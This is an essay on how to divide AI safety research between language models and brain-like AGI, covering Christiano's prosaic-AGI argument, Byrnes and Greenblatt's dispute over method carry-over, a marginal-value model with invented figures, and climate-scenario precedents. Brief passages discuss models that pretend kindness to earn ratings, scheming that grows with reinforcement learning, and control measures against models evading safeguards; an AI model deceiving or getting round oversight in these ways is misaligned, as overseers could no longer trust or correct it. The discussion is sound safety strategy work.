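Hybrids also complicate an exclusive list of answers. Manifold lets a creator split the winnings among several answers, so a hybrid could pay 60% to "transformer" and 40% to "state-space model". The price of "transformer" would then be its expected share of the winnings, and a price of 60% could mean either a 60% chance that a pure transformer wins or near certainty that a hybrid does. In the four-way market on whether transformers are the last technology before AGI, three of the answers begin with "No". The criteria, which an AI wrote, distinguish only "yes" from "no", so they give no rule for choosing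 among those three.

Most lists of mutually exclusive paths also need an "other" option, and someone will eventually want to list one of the paths it covers separately. Suppose that "other" trades at 20% and a trader holds 100 shares, each of which pays 1 mana if no listed path wins. The creator then adds "diffusion language model". Traders give it 8%, which leaves 12% for everything still unnamed. If the trader's shares now cover only the unnamed paths, their value falls from 20 mana to 12, although nothing has happened in AI research. A fair rule would also give her 100 shares in the new option, worth 8 mana, so that her shares still cover all the paths they covered when she bought them.

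A site that scores forecasts needs an equivalent rule. If a diffusion model wins, a forecaster who gave "other" 20% when it still included diffusion models should get credit for that 20%. Manifold explained that its older free-response markets instead used the creator's initial mana as an ante, so that answers added later had something to bet against. This helped the new answers but by itself did nothing for people who had bet that the winner was not yet on the list. Where a platform leaves those people unprotected, traders have a reason to avoid "other", so its price will be too low even if everyone expects an unlisted answer to win.

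## Dividing safety research between paradigms, with and without probabilities

A safety researcher has to choose her next project before she knows which paradigm will win. She can study today's language models or prepare for another kind of AI that might overtake them. Neither of the two best-known arguments about this choice follows the seemingly natural rule of dividing effort in proportion to the probabilities. Under that rule, language models would get 70% of the effort if they had a 70% chance of reaching transformative AI first.

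### Christiano's argument for known methods

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that work on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people want, should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI. He meant AGI built with roughly existing methods, without any fundamentally new discovery about how intelligence works. He expected developers to train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that do well.

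Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%. Much of his argument rested on timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, and he thought an early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic. In an extreme version, prosaic AGI has a 10% chance and always arrives within 15 years, while other paths have a combined 90% chance and always arrive later. The weights are then 10% × 10 = 1 for prosaic AGI and 90% × 1 = 0.9 for the other paths, so prosaic AGI deserves slightly more attention even though it is nine times less likely.

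He also thought researchers could start at once, because most of what they didn't yet know about the eventual system, such as its exact architecture, hardly affected the problem. Where a detail did matter, learning it in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely possibility. If one architecture has a 50% chance, a researcher who bets on it has a 50% chance of doing useful work, so knowing the architecture in advance could at most double her expected useful output. Even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, he expected it to share many techniques with prosaic AI, and therefore many of the same problems.

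Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If someone did show that prosaic AGI can't be aligned, AI researchers would have a strong reason to change course or to coordinate, so he thought trying to align it would be worthwhile either way.

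Language models have since made the 10% look very cautious, but they have also attracted most of the field. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes guesses that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. This may overstate what people believe, since Ryan Greenblatt, who seems to belong to that group, has no strong view on the matter. But what people work on matters more for dividing up research, and Byrnes had to scroll through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, to find one that didn't assume language models.

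### The case for preparing for something else

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered brain-like algorithm, but his case for working on its safety now depends less on that belief than on how little warning he expects. He predicts that the new paradigm will seem irrelevant until two years or less before superintelligence. If so, researchers who wait until it looks important will start too late. Safety work can start before the algorithm is discovered because researchers can already study brains.

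A 10% or 20% chance of brain-like AGI would be enough for this argument, just as 10% was enough for Christiano's. Byrnes has described brain-like AGI as one of three broad kinds of AGI, each likely enough to deserve contingency plans.

Preparing for a design that nobody has thought of is harder. Researchers can only look for problems that almost any design would have, such as how to specify a goal without leaving loopholes. But they may be able to narrow down the possible designs more than they expect. Christiano thought that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way for AGI to work could easily have assigned a probability of 10–20% to the cluster of methods he later called prosaic.

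### How much would present methods carry over?

If safety methods developed for language models also work on their successors, most of this disagreement hardly matters. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the successors will be much harder to make safe. A language model first learns to imitate human text, and people who write kindly are mostly not hiding a plan to betray anyone. Later training can therefore bring out lasting kind behaviour. A brain-like AGI would get its goals from rewards. Watching people be kind would teach it facts about people without making it want to be kind. Making it kind would require coding a reward function that produces kindness, which nobody knows how to do.

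Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competence to imitation. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after imitation, and 30% after reinforcement learning. In this example, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%, slightly below his 99%. He expects the share to fall as companies use more reinforcement learning, and he expects lying and scheming to become more of a concern as it falls. But if language models are becoming more like the systems he worries about, research on them should become more relevant to those systems.

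In a comment on the post, Greenblatt says that he expects many or most safety techniques to carry over, because both kinds of AI are machine learning. He names three:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network;
- control, a set of safeguards meant to hold even if the model is trying to get around them.

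He also expects developers to build language models into any new paradigm, so the old methods would still apply to part of the system. Christiano took a similar view in 2023, when he wrote that the basic paradigm that mattered for alignment had essentially not changed in more than ten years. Byrnes finds this baffling, because he thinks language models differ wildly from MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that taught itself board games and Atari games.

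RLHF has already moved from one paradigm to another. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated it in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, and he and other researchers later applied it to language models. This is good evidence that a technique can survive a change of paradigm, but weaker evidence that it will still make the system safe, which is what Byrnes doubts. A system can earn high ratings by being kind or by pretending to be, and he thinks the main reason to expect real kindness from today's models is that they learn by imitating humans. Greenblatt and Byrnes could both be right if safety techniques carry over to a new paradigm but reassuring results from today's models do not.

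Control seems the best candidate to carry over, since it already assumes a hostile model. But Byrnes points out that a brain-like AGI would keep learning after testing, so a test of what it can't do might soon be out of date. He is also sceptical of using AIs to supervise other AIs. He thinks a brain-like AGI able to do useful safety research would find it easier to invent superintelligence.

Newer language models haven't changed his mind. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) announces a substantial revision of his introduction to the subject, and the revised version still treats reward function design as a distinct, unsolved problem. Nobody can test the disagreement directly because no brain-like AGI exists to try the methods on.

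### What one more researcher is worth

An example with invented figures makes the effect of carry-over easier to see. Language models have a 70% chance of reaching transformative AI first, brain-like AI has a 25% chance, and other paths share the remaining 5%. In this example, 1,000 safety researchers work on language models and 20 work on brain-like AI.

Suppose that research has logarithmic returns, so that every doubling of the workforce is worth the same. Going from 20 people to 40 then achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If path *i* has probability *pᵢ*, stakes *sᵢ* (how much depends on making it safe) and *nᵢ* researchers, the value of all the research is the sum of

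*pᵢ* × *sᵢ* × ln *nᵢ*,

and one more person on path *i* adds about

*pᵢ* × *sᵢ* / *nᵢ*.

If the stakes are equal, the next person adds 0.70/1,000 = 0.0007 by working on language models and 0.25/20 = 0.0125 by working on brain-like AI, so she adds about 18 times as much on the less likely path.

Under these assumptions, someone who could reassign the whole field should divide it in proportion to the probabilities, with about 750 people on language models and 270 on brain-like AI. But nobody controls the whole field, and a funder who can add people without moving any should assign the next 337 to brain-like AI. After that, an additional person would be equally valuable on either path. If the funder can pay for only 100 people and assigns 74 to language models and 26 to brain-like AI to match the probabilities, she gets a little over half the value of assigning all 100 to brain-like AI.

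These results depend heavily on how fast returns diminish. If the value of research grows with the square root of the number of people, the advantage of brain-like AI falls from 18 times to 2.5 times. If returns don't diminish at all, the next person is 2.8 times more valuable on language models. The logarithm is also unrealistic for very small groups, because it implies that a path with no researchers has infinite marginal value, however unlikely the path is. One fix is to add a constant, such as 50, to the number of people on each path, which reduces the advantage from 18 times to about 5 times.

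### When ten points matter

Now suppose that a fraction *c* of each language-model researcher's work also helps with brain-like AI, and that nothing carries over in the other direction. Brain-like AI then has the equivalent of 20 + 1,000*c* researchers. The next person adds

0.25 / (20 + 1,000*c*)

if she works on brain-like AI, and

0.70/1,000 + *c* × 0.25 / (20 + 1,000*c*)

if she works on language models. The table divides the first by the second, for three pairs of probabilities. Above 1, she should choose brain-like AI.

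| Work that carries over | Language models 80%, brain-like 15% | 70% and 25% | 60% and 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 18 | 29 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from one path to the other changes her choice only in the 20% row. Raising carry-over from zero to 50% reverses her choice in every column. So Byrnes and Greenblatt's dispute about methods matters more here than a ten-point disagreement about the paths' probabilities.

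A ten-point increase matters more when a path starts with a low probability. Raising the probability of brain-like AI from 25% to 35% increases the marginal value of safety research on it by 40%, but raising another path's probability from 2% to 12% multiplies the marginal value of research on that path by six.

A single carry-over fraction may also mislead. If the hard part of making brain-like AI safe is writing the reward function, and none of the 1,000 people work on anything like that, this part may still have only 20 researchers while the others are crowded. The row for no carry-over then applies to it, even if the average carry-over is high.

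Timing can weaken the case for safety research on brain-like AI. If transformative AI comes within 15 years on the language-model path but later on the brain-like path, Christiano's discount factor of ten reduces the advantage from 18 to 1.8. He applies the discount because he expects other people to do more work later. This is plausible if early, weak versions of a new paradigm give researchers time to switch, as Greenblatt expects. If Byrnes is right that there will be hardly any warning, later researchers won't have time to help, and most of the discount should not apply.

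Tractability works the same way. Language models exist, so researchers can run experiments on them. If doubling the work on brain-like AI would achieve only a tenth as much as doubling the work on language models, that alone would also reduce the advantage to 1.8. Both discounts together reduce it to 0.18, so the next person should work on language models. Byrnes would reply that the stakes aren't equal either, because he thinks brain-like AI is much more dangerous without new safety work.

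### The climate precedent

Some people who plan for uncertain futures would object to the 70% and the 25% before considering any of these adjustments. Climate scientists had this argument at the start of the century. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, published forty scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 but declined to give probabilities for any of them. The next year, it reported that the scenarios implied warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C.

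The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of that range was, and that if experts didn't estimate the probabilities, less qualified people would guess them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, whereas emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet. They feared that spurious expert estimates would hide how uncertain the future was.

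Users of the IPCC's scenarios did supply probabilities. In the same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how the scenarios are grouped, as they would for any list. The forty scenarios belonged to four families, one of which had seventeen scenarios. That family gets a probability of 42.5% if every scenario is equally likely, but 25% if every family is.

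The IPCC's later scenarios also came without probabilities. Many researchers and journalists treated RCP8.5, the highest of the 2011 set, as "business as usual", although it was near the top of the range in the literature. By 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters were urging people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still gave no probabilities, but it noted that such high emissions were considered unlikely given recent developments in energy.

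Schneider's warning therefore looks right. Grübler and Nakicenovic also had a point. Cheaper renewable energy made very high emissions less likely, but its price fell partly because of policies that a forecaster in 2000 would have had to predict. The IPCC has separated the two kinds of uncertainty by giving probability ranges for how much the climate would warm under a particular scenario, but no probability for the scenario itself.

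A similar division is possible for AI. Whether language models would suffice for transformative AI does not depend on anyone's choices, but which path gets there first depends partly on what companies and governments decide to fund. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection therefore applies mainly to the second question.

### AI scenarios without probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations cites the IPCC's newer scenarios as an inspiration for its own. The Centre considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. The OECD has also published scenarios for AI in 2030 without assigning them probabilities. They range from stalled progress to acceleration.

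CFG still had to make judgements of likelihood. It began with nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI automates AI research, which give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it dropped all 128 combinations with an escalating AI race between the US and China but no automated research. Discarding a future as implausible is close to giving it a probability of zero. CFG's *The future of AI*, which presents the finished scenarios, also describes futures in which AI causes no disruption as "unlikely".

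CFG had a different reason for leaving out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It explained that it thought them less useful for policy, not less likely. A reader who gave each of the ten published endings a 10% probability would therefore overestimate the danger from open models.

Leaving out probabilities can also hide how extreme a scenario is. CFG's fastest scenario, "Take-off", assumed a score of 1.21 at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills on which 1 matches a strong reference solution. The median forecast on Metaculus was also 1.21, but a reader who didn't know that could have taken "Take-off" for the fastest progress possible.

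Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, makes a more general case for this kind of planning. It argues that neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters predict AI well enough to base strategy on a single forecast. One analysis found that Metaculus forecasters only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, although another had more favorable results. In a long tournament on existential risks, experts and forecasters debated for months without converging. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends testing each strategy against several plausible futures, and mentions the paradigm of transformative AI as one way they could differ. CFG's nine parameters don't include paradigm, so its scenarios give little help with dividing research between language models and other paradigms.

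Convergence Analysis concedes that a strategy usually works in some scenarios and fails in others, so planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely. Sarma and colleagues would postpone that decision. They advise planners to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and neglected instead of debating precise probabilities, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on its likelihood. They add that a decision-maker can't learn from "a 20% chance" of an event whether anything she does would change it. The marginal-value calculation has the same limitation, because the 70% and the 25% aren't enough to decide how to divide research without an estimate of what an extra researcher achieves.

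A planner can try to choose without probabilities by using minimax regret, a standard decision rule. She works out how far each plan falls short of the best plan for each scenario, then picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. With logarithmic returns and 100 new researchers to place, she would assign about 90 to brain-like AI and 10 to language models. But suppose she adds a third scenario, in which the winner is a computer made of lab-grown brain cells and only one person is working on its safety. She would now assign 54 researchers to brain-cell computers, 46 to brain-like AI and none to language models. The split is the same whether the new scenario has a 20% chance or one in a million. She therefore has to keep absurd scenarios off the list, which requires some idea of what is likely.

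### Implicit probabilities and ranges

Every division of effort fits some probabilities better than others. Suppose a field has 1,000 safety researchers working on language models and 20 on brain-like AI. If the stakes are equal, returns are logarithmic, and work on one paradigm doesn't help with the other, this split is right only if language models are 50 times as likely to come first, or about 98% to 2%. A funder who refuses to state probabilities but keeps paying for this split is acting as if she believed something close to that.

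She might have other reasons, though. If about 25% of the work carries over, the same split is right for probabilities of 70% and 25%. Her spending alone can't show which assumptions she holds, which is a good reason to write them down, even if the numbers are rough.

Writing down probabilities doesn't require a single number for each path. A forecaster can state ranges, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities, and check whether her decision is the same throughout. Suppose she gives brain-like AI 10–40% and language models the rest of 95%, which falls from 85% to 55% as the first figure rises. With no carry-over, the next person is 6 to 36 times more valuable on brain-like AI, so the choice is the same across the whole range. At 20% carry-over, the ratio runs from 0.5 to 2, so her probabilities no longer determine the choice.

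People who use ranges disagree about what to do then. A cautious rule picks the option with the best worst case, while a permissive one allows either. The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out in 2010 that the permissive rule can let someone turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose a forecaster gives a new paradigm a 10–80% chance of coming first. One bet loses $10 if it does and wins $15 if it doesn't, and a second bet reverses those payoffs. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in her range, so she may decline both, although together they would earn her $5 whatever happened.

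For dividing research, learning how much safety work carries over between paradigms may be more useful than refining the probabilities. If carry-over is only 5%, the ratio is between 1.6 and 6.8 across the full 10–40% range of probabilities, so brain-like AI is the better choice. At 50% carry-over, the ratio is below 1 throughout, and the next person should work on language models. Researchers can already gather some evidence on carry-over by testing safety methods designed for language models on agents that learn from rewards alone.
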